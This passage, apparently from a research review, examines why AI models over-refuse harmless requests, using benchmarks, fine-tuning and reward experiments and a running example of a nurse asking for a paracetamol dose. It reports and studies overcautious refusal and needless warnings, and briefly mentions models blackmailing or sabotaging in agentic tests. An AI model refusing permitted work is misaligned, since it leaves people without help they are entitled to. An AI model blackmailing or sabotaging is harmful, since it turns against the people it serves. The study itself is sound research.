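Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of this kind from people and models for *CASE-Bench*. The test pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. The contexts include details such as who is asking and why. Sun and colleagues report that context had a substantial effect on people's judgments (p < 0.0001). The p-value makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how many judgments changed.

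The seven models that Stanford lists agreed with the human majority between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. A model that ignored context would have agreed only half the time if people's verdicts had changed with the context in every pair, but it could do better if many verdicts stayed the same. The scores are therefore only indirect evidence that the models used the context. They also measure judgments about safety, and a model's refusals may not follow its judgments. Sun and colleagues found that models, particularly commercial ones, notably disagreed with people in safe contexts, which is where over-literal safety behavior would show up.

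A medical test called IatroBench comes closer to the nurse's case. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reports that researchers presented 22 clinical cases to five models, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The physician's version got more complete guidance. The models must therefore have had relevant knowledge that they left out of their answers to the patient, and they changed their answers according to who seemed to be asking. An automated judge found no harm from omission in 73% of the responses that a physician rated as harmful.

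Written context can also help when a model makes poor use of other information. In *AOR-Bench*, adding a text description of the background to a spoken request reduced over-refusal. When added text removes a refusal, the model may have lacked the facts before, or it may have had them in a form it couldn't use well.

Longer scenarios give less clear results. Yuan, Nie and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course, each with 20 requests that are harmless within it. Removing the context generally lowered full compliance, but only one of the four models, DeepSeek-Coder, refused outright much more often. Even with context, DeepSeek-R1's full compliance fell from 70% over the first five requests to 56% over all twenty. Only the first prompt included the scenario, and later prompts carried over at most the model's last four responses. A late refusal could therefore mean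 that the model no longer had the context it needed.

### When context makes refusal more likely

Adding a reason can also make refusals more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in an official competition. Three older models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that didn't. Students might have mentioned authorization mainly in sensitive requests, which would explain the gap, but the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7% when the researchers reworded requests to remove the claim. Some of that drop may be due to chance differences between runs, because the researchers describe rewording requests that models had already refused.

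If the effect is real, a model that still refuses after a user adds context may have understood the user's claim but distrusted it, rather than misunderstood it or followed a fixed rule. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to get around safety rules. Anyone can type "I am a nurse", and the claim is evidence of a harmless request only if people with harmless requests make it more often than people with harmful ones. Researchers could test for distrust by moving the same fact into the system prompt, where a user normally can't write. If the model then answers, it probably understood the fact the first time and doubted the user.

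A drop in refusals can also be misleading, because extra text may make a model more compliant without telling it anything about the request. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse effect. A fabricated earlier refusal in the conversation cut full compliance with ambiguous cybersecurity requests from 75.3% to 57.8%. Researchers should therefore also add the same context to a harmful request. If the ward setting gets an answer for both the nurse and a user who describes wanting to poison a patient, the added text has probably moved the cutoff without improving the model's judgment.

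These experiments also need more than one wording of each request. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks, and found that behavior on the ambiguous versions was brittle under paraphrasing. A nurse who gets an answer after adding context might have got one by rephrasing the question without that context.

### Where the criterion comes from

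These experiments can show that a model refuses too readily, but not how it came to do so. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave five models biology research requests under the same neutral system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 78.3% of the harmless ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 34.0% and Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.4%. The shared system prompt can't explain these differences, but the training examples, reward models, classifiers and company policies could all have contributed.

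The same problem applies to Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, in which the choice of model explained .942 of the variation in the criterion. That figure combines the effects of everything that differs between one developer's system and another's. To separate the effects of training examples and rewards, researchers have to change the training.

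## Experiments that change the training examples

The simplest way to test the effect of training examples is to train several copies of one model on different examples and compare what they refuse. If the copies differ in nothing else, the examples must be the cause of any consistent difference in refusals. Researchers have done this mostly with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which are small by current standards.

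### Taking the harm out of a training request

A model trained on examples of refusals without explanations might learn to associate refusal with any part of the request, including the harmless parts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests this by removing the harm from the training requests and checking whether the trained model still refuses what remains.

One training request asks how to force open a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal confidential papers. The researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in the request and rewrite it using only those. The rewritten version asks how to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents from an office "legally and securely". They then sent this version to GPT-4o and repeated the rewriting if GPT-4o would not answer.

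GPT-4o also paraphrased each rewritten request at three levels. Level 1 keeps every element and changes only the wording. Level 2 may drop one element, here the word "legally". Level 3 may drop anything, which here leaves only the question of how to safely obtain documents from an office.

The researchers started with an "uncensored" Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which refused very little. They trained one copy only on harmful requests and refusals. They trained another on helpful answers to harmless requests as well, giving the refusals a weight of 0.2 and the helpful answers a weight of 0.8. The table shows how often each copy refused the harmless rewrites.

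| Request | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 1 paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| Level 2 paraphrase | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Level 3 paraphrase | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

The "refusals only" column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse anything. In the last column, which is better evidence, refusals became less common as the requests became less like the training text, as we would expect if the model had learned to associate refusing with the harmless wording. Still, 45% is high for requests that share so little with the originals.

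### Matched examples as a repair

If harmless wording has come to trigger refusals, training on helpful answers to requests with the same wording should undo this. The researchers compared two sets of harmless training examples for the same Llama model. One was about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other was only 248 examples, which they built from the rewritten training requests.

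They repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, using a rule that checks whether an answer is harmful. All figures in the table are refusal rates.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, Alpaca | Fine-tuning, matched | Rule-based reward, Alpaca | Rule-based reward, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
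| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Hard harmless prompts from *OR-Bench* | 17% | 99.9% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 15% | 100% | 98% | 99.7% | 90% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the 248 matched examples worked better than the 22,000 general ones on every harmless test, and the model still refused 98% of the harmful requests. The closeness of the match also mattered. Refusals of everyday instructions rose from 21% to 55% when the researchers built the examples from level 2 paraphrases, and to 60% when they used level 3. The repair was only partial. The paper describes refusals as falling below their starting level, but its figures for this fine-tuned model are all above that level.

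Triggers do not easily explain the math results. School math problems share almost no wording with requests to rob an office, yet the model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of the math problems, and a Qwen model given the same treatment refused 30%. Fine-tuning had apparently made both models more likely to refuse in general, beyond the effect of any triggers they had learned.

### Does the effect survive a change of training method?

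Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to copy refusals, whereas the rule-based reward only scores answers that the model writes itself. The model trained on this reward with Alpaca still refused 67% of the harmless JailbreakBench requests and 98% of the *OR-Bench* prompts, but it refused hardly any math or database questions. Changing the method therefore left the model refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but largely eliminated refusals on unrelated topics, which probably came from copying.

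This comparison doesn't separate the effect of examples from the effect of rewards. If a refusal always passes the harm check, refusing is the safest response to any alarming prompt, so a lopsided reward could produce the same pattern even if triggers had no effect.

The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so their figures could also miss polite redirection.

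### Why refusal spreads to look-alikes

Training on one prompt also changes a model's answers to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used this fact to explain over-refusal. Suppose a training step teaches the model to give response y to prompt x. For another prompt x′, the probability of the same response changes by an amount roughly proportional to the similarity of the two prompts:

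ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is high when the same parameter changes affect the model's outputs for both prompts. If K is high for the nurse's question and a request for help with an overdose, every training step that teaches the model to refuse the overdose request also makes it more likely to refuse the nurse's question.

Lu and colleagues trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As training continued, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless look-alikes rose together. Training also had some effect on ordinary prompts. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10% partway through training. The similarity K between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and stayed fairly stable, which suggests that it dates from pretraining. However, they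 estimated K from only 25 prompts of each kind.

They then tried to break the link before teaching the model to refuse. They trained each model to represent 500 harmful prompts differently from the 250 harmless ones in *XSTest*, then gave it the usual safety training. In another version, they skipped the separation stage and added the *XSTest* prompts, with helpful answers, to the safety training. The table gives over-refusal rates on *OR-Bench*, which they had not used for training.

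| Model | Standard safety training | With answered look-alikes added | With separation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

Separation lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests by no more than two percentage points. But it also lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 56% to 51%.

The standard version and the version with separation learned from the same refusals, but the standard version refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. The effect of an example therefore depends on what the model could already tell apart. This result supports the weak-understanding explanation as much as the example-based one. The separation stage also worked without giving the model reasons, since the model only had to learn which prompts belonged to which group.

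### Training on refusals and reasons separately

According to the example-based account, models over-apply safety rules because their training examples lack reasons, so the most relevant experiment adds or removes those reasons. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided the refusals in a safety dataset into a statement that declines the request, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," and a reason that explains what is wrong with the request.

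They trained copies of four pretrained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests. The answers to the harmful requests contained the statement of refusal, the reason for it or both. An answer that gives only the reason still withholds help. For example, when asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on such answers replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

Kim and Kim also repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. The table gives over-refusal rates on *XSTest* and a similar set of harmless prompts. An automated judge counted partial refusals and answers with disclaimers as refusals, so the rates include forms of over-literal behavior that a keyword search would miss.

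| Model and number of safety examples | Statement only | Statement and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, 256 | 45% | 48% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 256 | 46% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 256 | 58% | 53% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 | 82% | 66% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B, 2,048 | 57% | 52% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2,048 | 61% | 57% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2,048 | 81% | 63% | 44% |

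None of these copies complied with more than 6% of the requests in either of the two main tests of harmful requests.

Removing the statement reduced over-refusal much more than adding a reason to each refusal did, which suggests that missing reasons are not the main problem. With 256 examples, adding reasons increased over-refusal in three of the four models. With 2,048, it reduced over-refusal in all four, by 16 to 18 points in Llama and Qwen but only 4 or 5 in Mistral and Gemma. The extra length of the reasons does not explain the gap, because one-sentence reasons, about as long as the statements, worked roughly as well as the full ones.

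The fixed opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal, even when it has nothing to do with refusing. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason raised Llama's over-refusal rate from 35% to 55%. The model probably learned to associate the phrase with safety answers, so once it had written the phrase, a warning or refusal was likely to follow.

In another test, the researchers created triggers on purpose. They trained models on reasons alone, but added a refusal statement whenever the harmful request contained a chosen word, such as "steal". Only about 51 of the 256 examples included the statement. Mistral's rate of answering harmless prompts containing "steal" fell from 68% to 40%, while its rates for four other alarming words fell by 4 to 12 points. The effect was smaller in Llama, and each rate comes from only 50 prompts. Still, this is the most direct evidence here that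 a model can learn to refuse because of a particular word. Training on refusals of harmful requests that mention a "maximum dose" could likewise make a model more likely to refuse the nurse's question.

The content of the reasons also matters. In one set of answers, the reasons named the requested action, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal". In another, the same reasons referred only to "this kind of behavior". Compared with the vague reasons, the specific ones reduced over-refusal by 9 to 15 points in the four models but slightly increased compliance with harmful requests. This supports the example-based account better than the comparison of statements and reasons does, because the format of the answers hardly changed. But even the specific reasons only describe what is wrong with a harmful request, not when the rule stops applying, which a model would need to know to answer the nurse.

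### Whether the content of a reason does the work

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied the effect of including reasons in training examples, using a habit unrelated to safety. They trained a small Qwen model on math solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects, where it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When they began each training solution with the model saying that it always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

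Adding a neutral sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers cannot explain why. Other filler sentences had smaller effects. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to reasons may therefore come from adding any repeated sentence.

The boxing sentence states a rule without giving its purpose. In this experiment the habit was meant to spread to new subjects, but with refusals that spread is the problem. A model that learned to write "I never give out drug doses" before declining would probably refuse the nurse more reliably. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a model on advice that explained why animal suffering matters. It expressed more concern for animals where they were relevant and answered coding questions normally. We would want a safety rule to be applied this selectively, but a coding question is much easier to tell apart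 from one about animals than the nurse's question is from a dangerous one.

Kutasov and colleagues' work on blackmail and sabotage is similarly ambiguous. In one version, they trained Claude on conversations in which people facing ethical dilemmas receive advice. When they left out the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of bad acts rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways besides adding better reasons.

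### Sufficient causes and actual causes

The fine-tuning experiments show that training examples can be enough to cause over-refusal in an ordinary pretrained model. A few hundred refusals were enough, without a reward model or a safety classifier. Kim and Kim found the same pattern in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so it is not limited to the 7-to-9-billion range. The effect also depends on what the model has already learned, because the same examples caused much less over-refusal after Lu and colleagues had taught their models to separate harmless look-alikes from harmful prompts.

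Suppose a hospital's assistant refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of paracetamol. Its training may have included thousands of bare refusals, a reward model may also have rewarded deference, and a classifier may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Any of these could be enough to cause the refusal, and we cannot tell from laboratory results with other models which was responsible.

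Released models also behave differently from models trained for experiments. Kim and Kim tested Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 17% of the harmless prompts. Their copies of the same base model refused 60% after training on full refusals and 35% after training on reasons alone. Meta's version complied with only 4% to 7% of harmful requests, so its lower refusal rate on harmless prompts did not come from answering everything. Something in Meta's training prevented or reversed much of the over-refusal, but Meta has not published the data that would show what it was.

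De la Fuente and Conmy found that further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase a behavior that a model had learned from earlier examples, while leaving its abilities intact. If a model becomes rigid from an early set of refusals, later training might likewise remove that rigidity before release.

To test whether the suspect training examples caused the hospital assistant's refusal, its developer could retrain it without them, keep everything else the same and ask the nurse's question again. An answer of 4 grams would show that the refusal had depended on those examples. Another refusal would be harder to interpret, since the examples and the rewards might each be enough to cause a refusal on their own.

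Developers can run this test, but outsiders usually can't because they lack the training data and the means to repeat the training. Kutasov and colleagues describe training with and without a reinforcement learning environment when they suspect it of causing a problem. In the blackmail case, they considered whether training had accidentally rewarded the behavior, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not covered models that use tools.

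## Experiments on rewards and audits of reward models

Developers can also keep the training examples and change the reward. If lopsided rewards cause over-refusal, a more balanced reward should reduce it.

### How a reward gap becomes a refusal

A model that pursued a high score without any limit could end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. As Lambert explains, most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then tries to maximize:

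average reward − β × KL

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the price of that movement. At the maximum, training has multiplied each response's starting probability by exp(reward / β) and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model can only refuse or answer, and call the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering the reward gap. The rescaling cancels out, which leaves:

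odds of refusing after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose the starting model refuses the nurse's question about paracetamol 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19. With a gap of 2 and a β of 0.5, training multiplies the odds by exp(4), or about 55, and the refusal probability rises to about 74%. A gap of 0.5 would raise it only to 12.5%. But if the developer also cut β to 0.1, the same gap of 0.5 would raise it to 89%.

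A gap of 2 can arise even if the reward model never scores refusing a harmless request above answering it. Suppose it gives 1 point for answering a harmless request, −59 for answering a harmful one and 0 for refusing. If 5% of the people who ask about maximum doses are in danger, and the language model cannot distinguish them from nurses, answering averages 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 59 = −2 points, so the gap is 2. With these rewards, refusing has the higher average score whenever more than 1 in 60 of the people asking are in danger. If the language model could recognize the nurse, the gap for the nurse's question would be −1, and training would cut the refusal probability from 5% to 0.7%.

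### Raters who preferred evasive answers

Anthropic described an early case of over-literal behavior in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Many of the models it was training recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic's 2026 constitution uses almost the same habit as an example of what a model might learn from a rigid rule. In 2022, however, the company blamed the reward, concluding that it had trained the models too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

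The harmlessness reward was easy to earn. A model could probably score very well on hostile prompts by recognizing that a request was harmful and replying "I can't answer that", without saying anything useful. During training, the model's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the reward model's training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the normal range.

Anthropic's method of collecting ratings made this worse. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then picked the more harmful of two responses. Their choices taught the reward model what to avoid, but gave it little guidance on how to answer a harmful request well, for example by explaining the danger and trying to talk the person out of it. Anthropic partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the balance of the training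 caused the problem.

Anthropic also trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. Those trained only on harmlessness ratings did worse than chance at picking the more helpful of two answers, so training an assistant on their scores would have tended to reward less helpful answers.

Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) traced the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier assistant to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, and an evasive reply contains little that could be harmful.

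In new comparison tests, Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness score of the assistant trained on the old ratings fell late in training, and its lead over a model trained only to be helpful shrank. The raters' preference for evasive answers seems to have depended on Anthropic's instructions. However, the new raters came from a different company, which could account for some of the change.

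The paper's main experiment replaced the human harmlessness ratings with the choices of a language model, which compared answers using 16 written principles. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive. We can't attribute this to the reward alone, because Bai and colleagues had first fine-tuned the assistant on revised answers that were rarely evasive. When they trained it too long on the new reward, it began giving a different stock response, telling people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

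### Llama 2's safety override

Meta trained two separate reward models for Llama 2, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and combined them with a rule. According to *Llama 2* (2023), a response received its safety score if either of these conditions held:

- Meta had tagged the prompt as one that might elicit an unsafe response.
- The response's safety score was below 0.15.

Otherwise the response received its helpfulness score. Helpfulness therefore did not affect the reward on a tagged prompt. Suppose Meta had tagged the nurse's question. If the correct dose scored 0.90 for both safety and helpfulness, and a referral to a doctor scored 0.95 for safety and 0.10 for helpfulness, Llama 2's rule would favor the referral, by 0.95 to 0.90. OpenAI's later reward for GPT-5, which multiplies the two scores, would favor the dose, by 0.81 to about 0.10.

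The nurse's question could plausibly have received a tag, because Meta's risk categories included "unqualified advice", such as medical advice. Meta told annotators that a good response should address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks to the user, and finally add further information if possible. A model following this order would begin its answer to the nurse with the risk of liver damage and might never give the number.

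The 0.15 threshold probably contributed less to over-refusal than the tags did. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, so it seldom penalized a safe answer. It also missed 45% of the unsafe responses.

Meta set β at 0.01 for its smaller models and 0.005 for its larger ones. At β = 0.01, the formula implies that a gap of 0.05 would raise a 5% refusal probability to 89%. But the formula describes where training would eventually end up, and Meta stopped after 200 to 400 rounds, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

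Meta also tested whether safety training made the model less helpful. It trained six versions on about 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the share of its roughly 100,000 safety examples from none to all. As that share grew, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. The model could still have over-refused harmless requests that look harmful, because such requests may be too rare in a general helpfulness test to change the average. The released Llama 2 fully refused 14% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest* even without a system prompt.

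We also can't trace those refusals to the override, because the model could have learned its caution from another part of its training. Meta generated answers with an instruction to be safe and responsible placed before the prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction.

### The same model under three rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) came closer to a controlled comparison in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness ratings. The second also learned from human safety ratings, and the third used written rules instead of those safety ratings.

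To apply the rules, a language model estimates the probability that a response has certain features, such as an apology, a refusal or a judgmental tone. The total reward is the helpfulness reward plus a weighted sum of these estimates. The weights depend on the type of request, so a refusal raises the reward when someone asks for malware and lowers it when someone asks how to kill a Python process.

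Reviewers then judged the responses without knowing which version had produced them. They considered 283 of the requests harmless and thought the model should refuse the other 70.

| Source of the safety reward | Harmless requests refused | Responses with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Human safety ratings | 15.3% | 0% |
| Written rules | 3.0% | 2.7% |

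The human ratings made the model refuse harmless requests about five times as often as the rules did. They also made it safer, so part of the difference in over-refusal may come from a stricter cutoff. If all the disallowed content came in response to the 70 harmful requests, the helpfulness-only model produced it for about 32% of them and the model trained with rules for about 14%. The rules more than halved the disallowed content while adding only about one percentage point of over-refusal, so they did more than make the model more likely to refuse.

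The first version of the model trained on human ratings refused every harmless request in OpenAI's tests. Mu and colleagues found that only a third of the harmless requests in the rating data came with a badly rated refusal, which would teach the model not to refuse. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to cause the over-refusal. They added a badly rated refusal to every harmless request and trained the model again, which reduced over-refusal to the 15.3% in the table.

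The faulty reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same score as helpful answers. According to the formula, a gap of zero leaves the odds of refusing unchanged, so these scores alone cannot explain the result. The language model was strongly rewarded for refusing harmful requests, and its refusals probably spread to harmless ones, as they did in Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. The scores on harmless requests did not discourage this, so a reward can produce over-refusal by failing to penalize it.

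Mu and colleagues also added the rules to the corrected human reward, using a medium-sized model. This cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points, which is good evidence that the reward had been causing much of it. Over-refusal also fell as the researchers used larger models to check the rules. The checkers' accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest, and with the small ones, the reward seemed mainly to encourage refusal. An inaccurate checker can therefore make an assistant overcautious even if the assistant interprets the request correctly.

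When the researchers multiplied all their hand-set weights for the rule-based reward by ten, over-refusal rose only from about 10% to 12%, which could be due to chance. (These figures assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, as its text implies.) But the larger weights strengthened both the penalty for refusing harmless requests and the penalty for harmful answers, so the reward became stronger without becoming more lopsided.

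### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision to refuse. They wanted a model to consider how a request might be harmful before deciding whether it was.

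On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model's reasoning for being harmful and its final answer for being safe. An automated moderation tool scored both, and they capped the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3 so that the model would not pursue it indefinitely. On harmless prompts, the reward was the average of a general helpfulness score and GPT-5-mini's judgment of whether the model had refused. Half of the training prompts were harmful and half were harmless, and a tenth of the harmless ones came from *OR-Bench*.

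The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar compared it with two models trained from the same starting point on the same prompts, and with TARS-7B, an earlier, larger model trained to reason about safety.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR-1.5B, separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| Same two rewards, applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| Reward for the safety of the answer only | 0.892 |
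| TARS-7B | 0.909 |

The combined score is the quadratic mean of the share of attacks the model resists and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it doesn't refuse, so it doesn't measure over-refusal alone. If resistance to attacks had stayed the same, the rise from 0.892 to 0.930 would mean that SEAR refused harmless prompts at a rate 7 to 9 percentage points lower than the model rewarded only for safe answers. But the whole rise could equally have come from better resistance to attacks. The score is also lenient, because a model that refused everything would still get 0.71.

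This comparison doesn't test the lopsided-reward explanation directly, because the reward on harmless prompts was the same in all three of Kim and Kumar's own models. One of their failed attempts is more relevant. When they applied both rewards to the whole response, the reasoning on harmful prompts kept growing more harmful, and the model's answers to harmless prompts became less helpful even though the reward for those prompts hadn't changed. As in OpenAI's first run, a reward meant for harmful requests seems to have affected the answers to harmless ones.

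### What reward models prefer

Researchers can also examine a reward model without training anything, by giving it several responses to the same request and comparing the scores. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, did this with five openly available reward models and with GPT-4o acting as a judge. For each request they used GPT-4o to write five responses:

- a direct refusal
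- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection to a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable detail and never openly refuses
- full compliance.

They also asked 480 people in the United States to rate such responses. Each person took part in eight short exchanges, imagining a harmless motive in half and a malicious motive in the other half. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The table gives the estimated average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

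| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 |

Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as one of four forms of refusal. People clearly preferred it to the other three, but the reward models often ranked it last of the four. The researchers suggest that these low rankings partly explain why the nine language models they tested seldom used it. That is plausible, but they did not train any models on these rewards, so they have not shown that the rewards caused the behavior.

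In the audit, several reward models ranked direct refusal first, but only when the user had a malicious motive. With harmless-looking questions and harmless motives, most shifted toward full or partial compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that partial compliance often came last in every condition, unless the models varied a great deal. They did disagree on the harmful-looking requests from *CASE-Bench*, where two ranked full compliance first whatever the motive. An assistant's caution could therefore depend on which reward model its developer chose.

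A low score for partial compliance is also weak evidence that a reward model causes over-refusal. If the nurse asked for the maximum dose of paracetamol and the assistant replied only that it is a common painkiller with a daily limit, the reply would partially comply but omit the dose, so a good reward model should score it low. Comparing full compliance with all other responses to harmless requests is a better test for over-refusal, and many of these reward models seem to have ranked those responses sensibly.

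Rewarding models for what users prefer would not be safe either. People liked full compliance best even when they imagined having a malicious motive, though they were only role-playing. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were told to pick the more harmless answer, had rewarded evasion. Raters seem to be able to push a model toward excessive compliance or excessive evasion, depending on what the developer asks them to judge.

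### Whether to blame the training method

In 2023, people commonly said that an overcautious model had had "too much RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) made a more careful version of this claim, linking refusals of basic requests to flaws in the training process, particularly developers' assumption that a higher reward score means a better assistant. In its table of common failures, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes excessive refusals to a single cause, a safety reward that is "too dominant".

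Lambert has since objected to blaming the method, which can train either a cautious or a permissive model, depending partly on the developer's guidelines for choosing data. If a company asks its raters to put harmlessness first and the model then refuses too much, training has done roughly what the company asked. Lambert adds that the accepted remedy is to change the training data, and that developers have become better at controlling the result as the field has matured.

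This objection is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning inherently makes models overcautious. Mu and colleagues used the same algorithm for all three of their models, and over-refusal ranged from 1.9% to 15.3% depending on the reward. But the objection does not refute the lopsided-reward explanation, because the developer chooses the reward. It shifts attention from the proximate cause to the distal one, in the terms used earlier.

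Some failures were also ones the developer did not want. OpenAI instructed raters that the model should comply with harmless requests, but the first model refused all of them. Anthropic had not intended to build an assistant that recommended therapy to anyone who complained. In both cases the data failed to express the goal, and training then amplified the mistake. Lambert accepts that results can differ from a developer's goals, and considers it an open question which errors in the process lead to failures such as over-refusal. The reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have learned from too little data, or later training may optimize too hard for its scores.

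### Reward models also learn from examples

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, so it can have the same problems as a model trained on examples of refusing. The standard method fits the scores so that the odds of raters preferring one response to another match exp(score difference). If refusals win three out of every four comparisons they appear in, and the reward model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, it will score refusals higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a β of 0.5, that gap would raise the probability of refusal from 5% to 32%, even though nobody decided to punish risky answers more heavily.

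OpenAI's first run fits both explanations. The reward failed to penalize needless refusals because the examples contained too few bad refusals. A reward model could also learn something like a refusal trigger if raters mostly saw the words "maximum dose" in requests where refusing was the better response.

Raters' choices can also teach a reward model to prefer needless redirection. Mu and colleagues describe raters who, when judging replies to people at risk of self-harm, favored those that included the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward the number itself.

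Many developers now have a language model make the comparisons, because each one costs less than a cent, compared with a dollar or more for a person. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but more biased. A consistent bias toward caution could do more damage than scattered human errors, because training would reinforce it every time. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) notes that AI judges tend to favor longer answers. That might count against a one-line refusal, but it could also reward an assistant for adding unnecessary warnings when it gives the correct dose.

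The example-based account attributes rigidity to missing reasons, but none of these experiments tests the effect of reasons separately. OpenAI's rules specify which responses are good but not why, and they still kept over-refusal to 3%. The correction to its human ratings added examples of bad refusals, also without reasons. Both results suggest that a developer can remove much of the rigidity just by making clear which refusals are wrong. To find out whether reasons would help further, researchers could train two reward models on the same comparisons, include the raters' reasons in only one of them, and test which of the resulting assistants gives the nurse the dose.

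## Comparisons between smaller and larger models

If small models over-refuse because they misread context, larger models should be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (a higher d'). They should refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. If a larger model refuses less of both, its cutoff for refusing has moved, and the comparison is little evidence about whether it understands context better.

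### Anthropic's explanation for Claude 3

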